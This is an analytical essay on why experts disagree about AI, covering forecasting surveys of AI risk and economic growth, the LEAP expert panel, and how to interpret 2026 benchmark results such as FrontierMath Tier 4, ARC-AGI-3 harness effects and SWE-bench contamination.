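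The groups did disagree about many other events before 2030. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the American government would require testing before companies release AI systems, and the sceptics gave 10%. But the answer to this question wouldn't have changed the median participant's view of the risk in either group. Each group would have changed its view most if people it already trusted had changed their minds. For the sceptics these were superforecasters, and for the concerned group they were well-known researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. People may reasonably treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but a dispute can continue despite a good deal of evidence if each side waits for its own experts.

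The groups came much closer when they considered the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30% that AI would do severe harm to humanity, and the concerned group gave 40%. This suggests that they disagree mainly about how soon the harm would come, though the organisers had also changed the list of outcomes, which may explain some of the agreement. The new question covered extinction, a halving of the population and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. Someone who thinks extinction nearly impossible might still think such a fall in well-being quite likely.

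Another forecast helps to separate the two changes. The participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. That outcome is broader than existential catastrophe, but the timeframe is nearly the same. The concerned group said 32% and the sceptics said 1%. The gap shrank in relative terms, from well over a hundredfold to about thirtyfold, but grew from about 20 to 31 percentage points. Including outcomes with survivors was clearly not enough to produce agreement, so the longer period probably explains much of it. The forecast didn't cover low well-being, so this comparison can't show how much that contributed.

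Other answers support the view that the disagreement is about speed. Nearly everyone expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But when the organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thus expected more than three centuries to pass between AI being able to do nearly all valuable mental work and AI being in charge. The two groups disagreed mostly about AI's effect, and the sceptics' position is much closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than to Marcus's.

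The question about displacement is vague, though. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the question covered people who defer to AI advisers that faithfully serve their interests, or people who gradually turn themselves into AI. Someone who counts such cases will give an earlier date than someone who doesn't, even if both expect the same events.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a reader suggested that this last difference arose simply because anyone who predicts a break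 with the past needs a theory of why it will happen, while anyone who predicts continuity can point to the record. Another reader accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong.

The researchers later published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Most of the questions they asked in 2023 will have answers by 2030. Those answers will show which group predicted the years up to then better, but they may be weak evidence of which group is right about 2100, let alone the next thousand years. Most evidence on forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions whose answers were known within two years.

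## Surveys that separate the pace of progress from its effects

The 22 participants in the 2023 project on AI risk disagreed mostly about AI's effects, but the organisers had picked them for their opposing views. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several hundred people how far AI would advance by 2030, and what would happen to American growth and jobs if it advanced slowly, moderately or rapidly. They concluded that experts disagree about the economy mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to it, and that differing views on how soon such AI will exist explain very little.

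### What the survey asked

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited. Giving more weight to under-represented economists made little difference to the results.

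Everyone read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030 and estimated how likely each was to be the best match. The table summarises the descriptions, with the economists' answers underneath.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI can do half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day | AI can do almost all jobs that take five days | AI is better than any freelance programmer |
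| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or days |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as quickly as people | Help in any home or factory |
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Median yearly growth, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Median yearly growth, 2045–49 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
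| Median share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

The descriptions concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if an AI system can perform the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

Participants also gave an overall forecast for each outcome, based on everything they believed about AI and the rest of the economy. Karger and colleagues mostly treat the two groups of AI professionals as one.

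| Group | Median chance of the rapid scenario | Growth 2045–49, overall | Growth 2045–49, if rapid | Labour force 2050, overall | Labour force 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI professionals | 15% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 19% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

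About 62% of American adults are currently in the labour force, meaning they have a job or are looking for one. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect that share to fall by 7 percentage points by 2050. They expect a fall of 2.8 points even in the slow scenario, mostly because the population is ageing, so the team attributes the other 4.2 points, or roughly 10 million people, to AI.

These changes would be large, but all have precedents. The American economy grew by an average of about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, and no group's median forecast is close to the 30% a year that some writers on AI discuss.

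Although the economists on average gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, their median overall growth forecast for 2025–29 was 2.5% a year, against 2.4% over the previous five years. Most government and private forecasters expected even less, around 2%. In their written explanations, the economists most often said that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, falling immigration and shortages of energy and chips. The argument about slow spread is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, and it comes from a group that mostly expects AI to improve a good deal.

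The economists were much less sure about the rapid scenario than about the future in general. In that scenario, they typically gave a 10% chance that growth in 2045–49 would be below 1% a year and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%. One participant explained that rapid progress could raise productivity and speed up innovation, but could also bring costly retooling and systems that fail in complicated settings.

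### Two ways to disagree about growth

An overall forecast is the average of the forecasts for each scenario, weighted by each scenario's probability. Two people's overall forecasts can therefore differ because they give the scenarios different probabilities or because they expect different growth within each scenario. Here are three invented forecasters.

| Forecaster | Chance of slow, moderate, rapid | Growth in each | Overall growth |
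|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 35%, 15% | 2.0%, 2.5%, 3.5% | 2.4% |
| B | 15%, 35%, 50% | 2.0%, 2.5%, 3.5% | 2.9% |
| C | 50%, 35%, 15% | 2.0%, 3.0%, 8.0% | 3.25% |

A's figure is 0.50 × 2.0 + 0.35 × 2.5 + 0.15 × 3.5. A and B disagree only about pace, and A and C only about effects. B and C disagree about both, which we might miss if we saw only the last column, where their figures are close.

Beliefs about pace also change a forecast more when the forecaster expects large effects. Adopting B's probabilities would raise A's forecast by half a point, but it would raise C's by 2.1 points, from 3.25% to 5.35%. So even if beliefs about pace hardly change the forecasts of people like A, they could greatly change those of people like C.

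### The case that the disagreement is about AI

The economist Tom Cunningham thinks published growth forecasts differ mainly because forecasters expect AI to progress at different rates. Karger and colleagues quote his summary: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, they differ much less about AI's present economic impact, how quickly firms adopt it, or how well its services can replace human ones.

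*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a companion draft, collects fourteen forecasts. In twelve of them AI adds less than three percentage points a year to growth, and in the other two it adds 18 and 30 points.

The contrast between Daron Acemoglu and Anton Korinek supports Cunningham best. Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could affect 20% of the tasks in the American economy. He assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks, and will save 27% of the labour cost of each. This gives a productivity gain of at most 0.71% over the decade. Korinek and Donghyun Suh instead assume that AI can do every task within twenty years, and get growth of about 18% a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also traces the gap first to which work AI can do. One could accept both calculations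 and ask only which kind of AI is coming. Karger and colleagues concede that much of the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic models may come from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do.

Other forecasts in the collection fit Cunningham's view less well. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times his result. One input to the formula is the share of tasks that AI could affect, which is about AI. Another is the share that firms would find it profitable to automate, which also depends on wages, prices and management. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the model that gives 30% growth, has said he doesn't expect that in the United States over the next ten years. He expects such growth to take longer, which is a point about pace, and he isn't certain that the model is right,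 which may well be a doubt about economics.

Published forecasts can't settle whether people disagree about the speed of AI progress or its effects, because each author assumes a different future for AI. A survey can do better if all respondents answer questions about the same three futures.

### How the researchers split the disagreement

Karger and colleagues used a standard statistical method called variance decomposition. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is, by averaging their squared distances from the mean. Suppose we picked one of the economists at random, used her probabilities to draw a scenario, and then drew a growth rate from the range she considers possible in that scenario. Repeating this thousands of times would produce a wide spread of growth rates. The researchers calculated how much of that spread comes from each step.

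To do so, the researchers needed a full range of possibilities from each person. Participants had given low, middle and high figures for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario, and the researchers fitted a curve to each set. Participants had given only middle figures for the slow and moderate scenarios, so the researchers merged those two and calculated what the merged forecast would have to be to match the overall forecast. For example, Forecaster A expects 2.4% overall and 3.5% in a rapid scenario that has a 15% chance, so the merged scenario must average 2.2%.

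For some people, the calculation gave a negative variance, which is impossible, so the researchers dropped those forecasts. In the main text, they report dropping 11% to 21% of economists' forecasts, depending on the question, but in the appendix they report about 6% to 16%.

For the remaining economists, the variance divides into four parts.

| Where the variation comes from | Growth 2025–29 | Growth 2045–49 | Labour force 2050 |
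|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the economy in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the economy in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The first and third rows measure the uncertainty each economist would have even if all her colleagues agreed with her. They make up most of the total, so the economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts is larger than their disagreement with each other. The second and fourth rows measure the two kinds of disagreement. In the first column, disagreement about effects is about fifty times as large as disagreement about pace. Variance uses squared distances, so this ratio overstates the difference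 in the forecasts themselves. Disagreement about effects typically moves an economist's growth forecast by about 0.6 percentage points, and disagreement about pace moves it by less than 0.1.

The share for pace is tiny because these economists don't expect rapid progress to change growth very much. The calculation multiplies the variance of the probabilities people give the rapid scenario by the square of the gap in average growth between that scenario and the others. The published figures imply a gap of about one percentage point for 2025–29. A quarter of the economists give rapid progress a probability below about 7%, and a quarter give it 20% or more. Moving from 7% to 20% would add only about 0.13 percentage points to expected growth.

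The formula doesn't guarantee this result. In an appendix, the researchers invent two forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Both expect little more than 2% growth otherwise. For this pair, disagreement about pace accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement about effects for 3%. A survey of people with similar views would have supported Cunningham.

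### How much of this is really about effects?

The researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so they count disagreement over which of the two is more likely as disagreement about effects rather than pace. The economists disagree most about the probability of the slow scenario, with the middle half giving it anything from 17% to 60%. Median forecast growth for 2025–29 is 0.6 percentage points lower in the slow scenario than in the moderate one, so moving 43 points of probability from one to the other changes expected growth by about 0.26 points. The middle half of economists differ by more than that within each scenario, with forecasts of 1.5% to 2.2% for slow and 2.2% to 3.0% for moderate. By this rough estimate, disagreement within the scenarios is still larger, but by a factor of about eight in variance, well below fifty.

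Some of the remaining disagreement isn't about AI, either. AI is only an assistant in the slow scenario, so economists who differ by 0.7 points there may be thinking mainly of trade or immigration. The merged slow and moderate scenarios account for about two thirds of the disagreement about growth within scenarios, but partly because economists think them so likely. After adjusting for likelihood, economists disagree more than three times as much about the rapid scenario as about the merged ones, as we would expect if they disagreed about the effects of very capable AI.

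Another problem, which Karger and colleagues raise themselves, is that two people who accept the rapid scenario may picture different AI, because the scenario covers robots as well as office work and has no upper limit. They think this made little difference, because participants who departed from the description mostly did so in the same direction, towards faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

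The dates are a more serious problem. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, when the AI in the rapid scenario would still be arriving. We can therefore learn little from a small effect on growth in those years about what such AI would do once it existed. The second forecast covers 2045 to 2049, after fifteen more years of progress that the scenarios don't describe. Suppose two economists agree about 2030, but one expects AI to replace most office workers by 2035 and the other by 2060. They will give very different figures for the labour force in 2050. The researchers' method would count this as a disagreement about effects, although it is about pace. This may be why disagreement within scenarios accounts for 11.6% of the variance in economists' labour-force forecasts for 2030 but 39.7% for 2050. Among the AI professionals it reaches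 61.7%.

The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one stated in the paper, namely that disagreement about whether progress will be rapid by 2030 isn't the main reason economists' forecasts differ. The forecasts could still differ because economists have different expectations for 2030 to 2050.

The best evidence against Cunningham doesn't depend on the decomposition. The researchers told economists to assume that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and the median economist still expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. Korinek and Suh, who assume something fairly similar, calculate 18%. That gap is hard to explain unless they disagree about economics. However, some participants may not have fully accepted the assumption, and the researchers also suspect that people stayed too close to the historical figures, which the survey displayed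 prominently.

### How experts' views have changed since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, since June 2025. Every month it surveys more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It surveys superforecasters and members of the public as well. Many of the same people take part each time, so the Institute can see whether they change their minds, and it can eventually score their forecasts.

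In February 2026 the panel answered a shorter version of the economic survey. Karger and colleagues report that LEAP's median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main study, but forecast the same growth of 2.5% a year for 2025–29. If rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth in those years, we would expect this, because making it ten points more likely would raise the forecast by only a tenth of a point. For 2045–49 LEAP's economists forecast 3.0%, half a point higher.

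Karger and colleagues note that the LEAP survey took place near the end of theirs, and suggest that people may have come to expect faster progress by then. LEAP's earlier results give little support to this explanation. In its first survey, in mid-2025, experts already gave the rapid scenario an average of 23%, compared with a median of 20% in February. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but the figures show no sign of a rise. The two studies may simply have recruited different people.

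The panel also included 51 computer scientists, a group missing from the main study. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, they gave a median forecast that 50% of American adults would be in the labour force in 2050, and the middle half of their answers ran from 30% to 57%. For LEAP's economists, the median was 55% and the middle half ran from 47% to about 60%. The computer scientists, who are closest to the technology, therefore disagreed more among themselves than the economists did about its effect on work, even though they all started from the same description of AI in 2030.

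The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the most useful source for dates, a LEAP survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system on sale that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

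People often quote the 2050 figure without the condition. With the 80% taken into account, the typical expert gives AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The forecast is also for when most of the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, so someone who expects colleagues to be slow to admit it should give a later date.

These experts disagree with the fast-progress forecasters about pace. In late 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI, under a definition at least as demanding, was 2030. He also expects enormous effects, which makes him more like forecaster C than forecaster A. If the sample had included many people like him, disagreement about pace would probably have accounted for much more of the variance.

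The panel expected faster progress on software tasks. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. In May 2026 METR found that AI could complete 3.1-hour tasks with 80% success, already close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert had forecast for the end of the year.

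The Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first survey about how important AI will be by 2040. It uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the averages rose modestly over nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Across both groups, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by as much. Someone could raise their forecast because they now expect faster progress or larger effects, and the answers don't show which.

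### Problems with the three scenarios

Critics objected that even LEAP's slow scenario, which closely resembles the one in the economic survey, describes remarkable AI. In the full version, AI can plan and book a week's family holiday as well as a discerning travel agent, and it matches a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour. One critic thought this was AGI or very close to it. Participants who expected less progress still had to assign their probability to this scenario, and the critics worried that calling it "slow" would make such progress seem like the minimum.

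A co-author of the survey replied that participants only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and that adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. This is a reasonable defence, but the question still doesn't distinguish between sceptics who expect different amounts of progress. Both teams in the Asterisk essay said they wouldn't be that surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Someone who expects that would choose "slow", as would someone who expects the excellent travel agent. If they then forecast different growth, the decomposition would count their disagreement as one about effects.

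Critics also found a mistake in how the Institute had reported LEAP's first results. It had said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario at the end of 2030. A predicted share of votes isn't a probability. An expert who was certain that 60% of the panel would choose "moderate" and 20% would choose each of the other two scenarios would answer 20% for "rapid", even though she thought it had no chance of being the panel's first choice.

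The Institute worded the question this way so that it could score the answers later, since there is no official measure of whether progress was rapid. After the criticism, it changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Predicted votes probably understate how much people disagree about pace, because even someone who is sure of the outcome will expect some colleagues to vote differently. Karger and colleagues describe the figures in their own study as probabilities, and their decomposition requires probabilities.

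The author who defended the scenarios also mentioned that some participants thought the slow one had already happened, while the critic took the same description for something close to AGI. The scenarios were meant to separate views about the future, but people can't agree on how far away a scenario is if they disagree about what AI can do now. The surveys covered the American economy up to 2050, and their results don't show which of these readers is right about today's systems.

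## Benchmark results and what each group takes them to show

People disagree about what AI systems can do now, even though anyone can look up their benchmark scores. The argument continued after AI systems came close to full marks in 2026 on two tests that had looked far out of reach when released.

### From 5% to 97.6% on research mathematics

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024 because older tests no longer distinguished between the best models. In July 2025 it added Tier 4, a set of 50 much harder problems, most written by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author did a few weeks of research and turned the result into a question whose answer a computer can check.

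The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at that point was about 5%, according to henry's (2026) article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. All the models together had solved three problems, and only by relying on correct assumptions that they had not justified. Epoch warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

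The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version because it had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. It corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If the answer key was wrong for all 19, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62% on the original 50. Epoch keeps 41 of the remaining 43 problems private, so Astra's score corresponds to 40 right answers out of 41.

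Correcting the benchmark's errors explains some of the rise, but probably not most of it. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% on the old version, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, or 18 of the 48 problems then private. If all 18 were among the 30 or so problems without errors, GPT-5.4 Pro solved about 60% of those, so the correction could account for a jump of roughly 20 points. It can't account for the earlier rise from 5% to 38%, or for differences between models on the new version. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on that version and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%.

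Fast-progress forecasters can reasonably take this as evidence of both how capable the models are and how quickly they are improving. Mathematicians wrote the problems to stay difficult, yet the leading models went from solving almost none to almost all of them in little more than a year. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, also says that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

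A sceptic can accept the scores but dispute that they show how fast AI is improving. If the problems in a test are all about equally hard, a modest improvement in ability can take a model from solving hardly any of them to solving nearly all. A rise from 5% to 97.6% therefore doesn't mean that mathematical ability grew twentyfold. Scores near 100% also can't show whether progress is still accelerating, because they have little room left to rise.

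### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how many actions the player takes, since someone who understands a game wastes few moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisers tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game.

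That spring, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported on an analysis of 160 games played by two of them. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but not that it had to line up the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout.

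Astra's two scores in September came from different harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes between moves. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

OpenAI had already complained about the standard set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The software maker Strands Agents later claimed an almost perfect score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, using its own harness.

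| Model | Official or standard harness | Fuller harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% (Strands Agents' claim) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had made this comparison. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two models released within months of each other.

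The harness affected Astra's score more than how long the model reasoned. With OpenAI's features and the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7%, far above its best result with the standard harness. The 99.9% result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% result.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet thinks it is fair to count the higher score if it came from general settings that were available to every customer and weren't developed for the test. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. Fast-progress forecasters can go further and argue that official scores understate what models can do, because companies will deploy them with memory and tools. A sceptic can reply that if extra software adds 37 points, the score describes a whole product, and people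 shouldn't quote it as the intelligence of a model.

The result also bears on the dispute between Marcus and Amodei about whether recent gains come from the models or from the software around them. The software clearly made a large difference on these games. But it supplied memory and no rules about how to play, so it isn't much like the hand-written symbolic AI that Marcus called for in 2022. Astra invented its own symbolic notation for each game, a compact algebraic shorthand that it used in its notes to record objects, coordinates and planned moves.

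Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily" vindicating, since he had argued for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade. He also called the system impressive and a probable advance, but he questioned how robust the ability is and expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize partly agrees. Its games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

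### Leaked answers and faulty grading

Sceptics often suspect that a benchmark's problems, or even the answers, were in a language model's training data, which can include much of the internet. A high score would then show memory rather than skill.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that involve repairing faults in public software projects. The projects' own repairs are also on the internet. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. OpenAI had also audited 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 tasks, or one in six of the whole set.

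Leaks raise scores, while tests that reject good work lower them. Together, the two defects make scores near the top very hard to interpret. Suppose a test only accepts a repair that uses a function name the task description never mentions. A model that remembered the original repair would pass where an excellent programmer would fail.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, found many faulty tasks there as well. In April, *How OpenAI’s recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic’s gated Claude Mythos* (Buntz, 2026) had already marked the SWE-bench Pro scores with a warning about memorisation. It listed scores of 77.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI therefore had something to gain from casting doubt on the test, though that doesn't make the faults less real.

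To a sceptic, the audits show that people spent years quoting scores that partly measured memorisation and luck. A fast-progress forecaster can reply that flaws in the hardest sixth of the tasks mattered little when models could solve only a tenth of them, and matter most once models have solved nearly all the rest.

FrontierMath provides better evidence about suspected leaks, even though OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. In the old Tier 4, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. If this access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the 28 than on the other 20.

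| Model | Problems OpenAI could see | Problems Epoch held back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 25% | 55% |

They did worse on the 28 problems OpenAI could see, but this doesn't quite rule out a leak, because those problems may be harder. On the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did somewhat better on the problems OpenAI could see (52% to 42%). Epoch considers none of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. But OpenAI's access can't explain the 88% that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored on the new Tier 4, because Anthropic had no such access.

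OpenAI noticed during testing that FrontierMath had more errors than expected. Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked them. This kind of review may be better at catching errors where the models disagree with the answer key than errors that a model shares with the key, so the remaining errors could slightly favour the models. The effect is probably small because mathematicians checked each flagged problem, but it is a reason not to make much of the difference between 90% and 98%.

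### Tasks chosen because a computer can grade them

Even a sound, secret test can mislead if its designers left out everything that is hard to grade. FrontierMath grades only a final answer, submitted as a short computer program, and not the argument behind it. A model can sometimes work out small cases, spot a pattern and guess the rest. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that AI systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts of this kind, but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

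Open problems avoid several of these difficulties. No answer exists to leak, and if the model has to write its proof in Lean, a computer checks every step. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* describes results that an early version of Astra produced in fields such as group theory and sphere packing. Finding all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for Sol. As Mowshowitz cautions, a valid Lean proof might still not prove what its authors claim, so someone has to check that the statement in Lean matches the original problem.

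Lists of successes also leave out the failures. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success, though it hadn't spent much on each. To measure a success rate, researchers need to choose the problems beforehand. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom did this with 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. Bloom picked them from 652 for their interest and difficulty, and each AI system could spend $300 per problem. Astra solved two, or 3%.

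The two groups can read that 3% differently. A sceptic can compare it with 97.6% and conclude that research is far harder than any exam with known answers. A fast-progress forecaster can point out that mathematicians had solved none of the 68 problems, and that two solutions for about $20,000 in total would be a good return on a research grant. Both are right about what models can do now, but we can't infer the rate of progress from a single score. The next few models' scores on the same problems will be better evidence of that rate.

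*But Dumbo could already fly?*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, accepts that an unreleased OpenAI model had earlier disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture in geometry, but asks for a comparison with older models. If they could have done the same, the result came from someone finally asking a model or searching harder, and isn't evidence that models are improving quickly. A mathematician did get the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce it. Similarly, Sol and Fable had both proved one of Astra's ten results from an ordinary chat window. Such findings raise the estimate of what the older models could do and lower the estimate of how much the newest one improved on them.

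Marcus expects Astra to do best where computers can check answers, but progress is uneven even there. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a capability index, where higher is better. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

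### Whether a high score means useful work

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about validity apply even to a benchmark that is secret, correct and difficult, because a job includes much that no test of separate tasks contains. Kokotajlo's team accept that there is a gap between scores and usefulness and dispute only its size, which nobody can determine from the benchmark itself.

OpenAI's announcement reports that Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, taking about 40 minutes on each. Sol completed 65.7%. Astra missed one research-level mathematics problem in 41 but failed more than a quarter of these tasks with ordinary software. Someone who knew only its mathematics score would probably have expected it to do much better. OSWorld 2.0 is also a benchmark, and real office work is messier.

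OpenAI's GDPval test comes closer to paid work. It consists of assignments from dozens of occupations, and professionals judge the results. But OpenAI had published no GDPval score for Astra by late October (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, 2026). The company defines AGI by economically valuable work, so a GDPval score would have been more relevant than a score on puzzle games.

Another approach is to see whether experts choose to use the systems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to admit using AI. Still, it suggests that high scores in mathematics are related to usefulness to mathematicians, the link that Narayanan and Kapoor question. It provides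 little evidence about whether the same is true in law or accounting.

Measuring real work directly can also mislead. In her dialogue with Narayanan, Cotra mentioned a proposal by the writer Steve Newman to track the share of live issues in software projects that AI solves instead of people. She pointed out that once AI can solve one kind of issue, people will hand all such issues to it, leaving only the ones it can't solve. The measured share could stay low while AI became steadily more useful. Fixed benchmarks have the opposite problem, because scores reach 100% while plenty of work remains. Narayanan prefers something between benchmarks and impressions, such as trials in which some people get an AI tool and others don't.

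### The gap between capability and reliability

A system is capable of a task if it can do it at all, and reliable if it does it nearly every time. An average score can hide the difference. Two agents could each score 75%, one by always succeeding on three quarters of the tasks and always failing on the rest, the other by succeeding three times in four on every task. A company could learn which tasks to trust the first agent with, but it would have to check everything the second one did.

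FrontierMath's results show some of this inconsistency. Before Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro, earlier models had solved 13 Tier 4 problems between them. GPT-5.2 Pro solved four new ones but missed two of the 13. Epoch calls the tier saturated when each problem has been solved at least once by some model, so the term describes capability rather than consistency. METR's time horizons also show inconsistency, since the tasks models complete half the time are much longer than those they complete 80% of the time.

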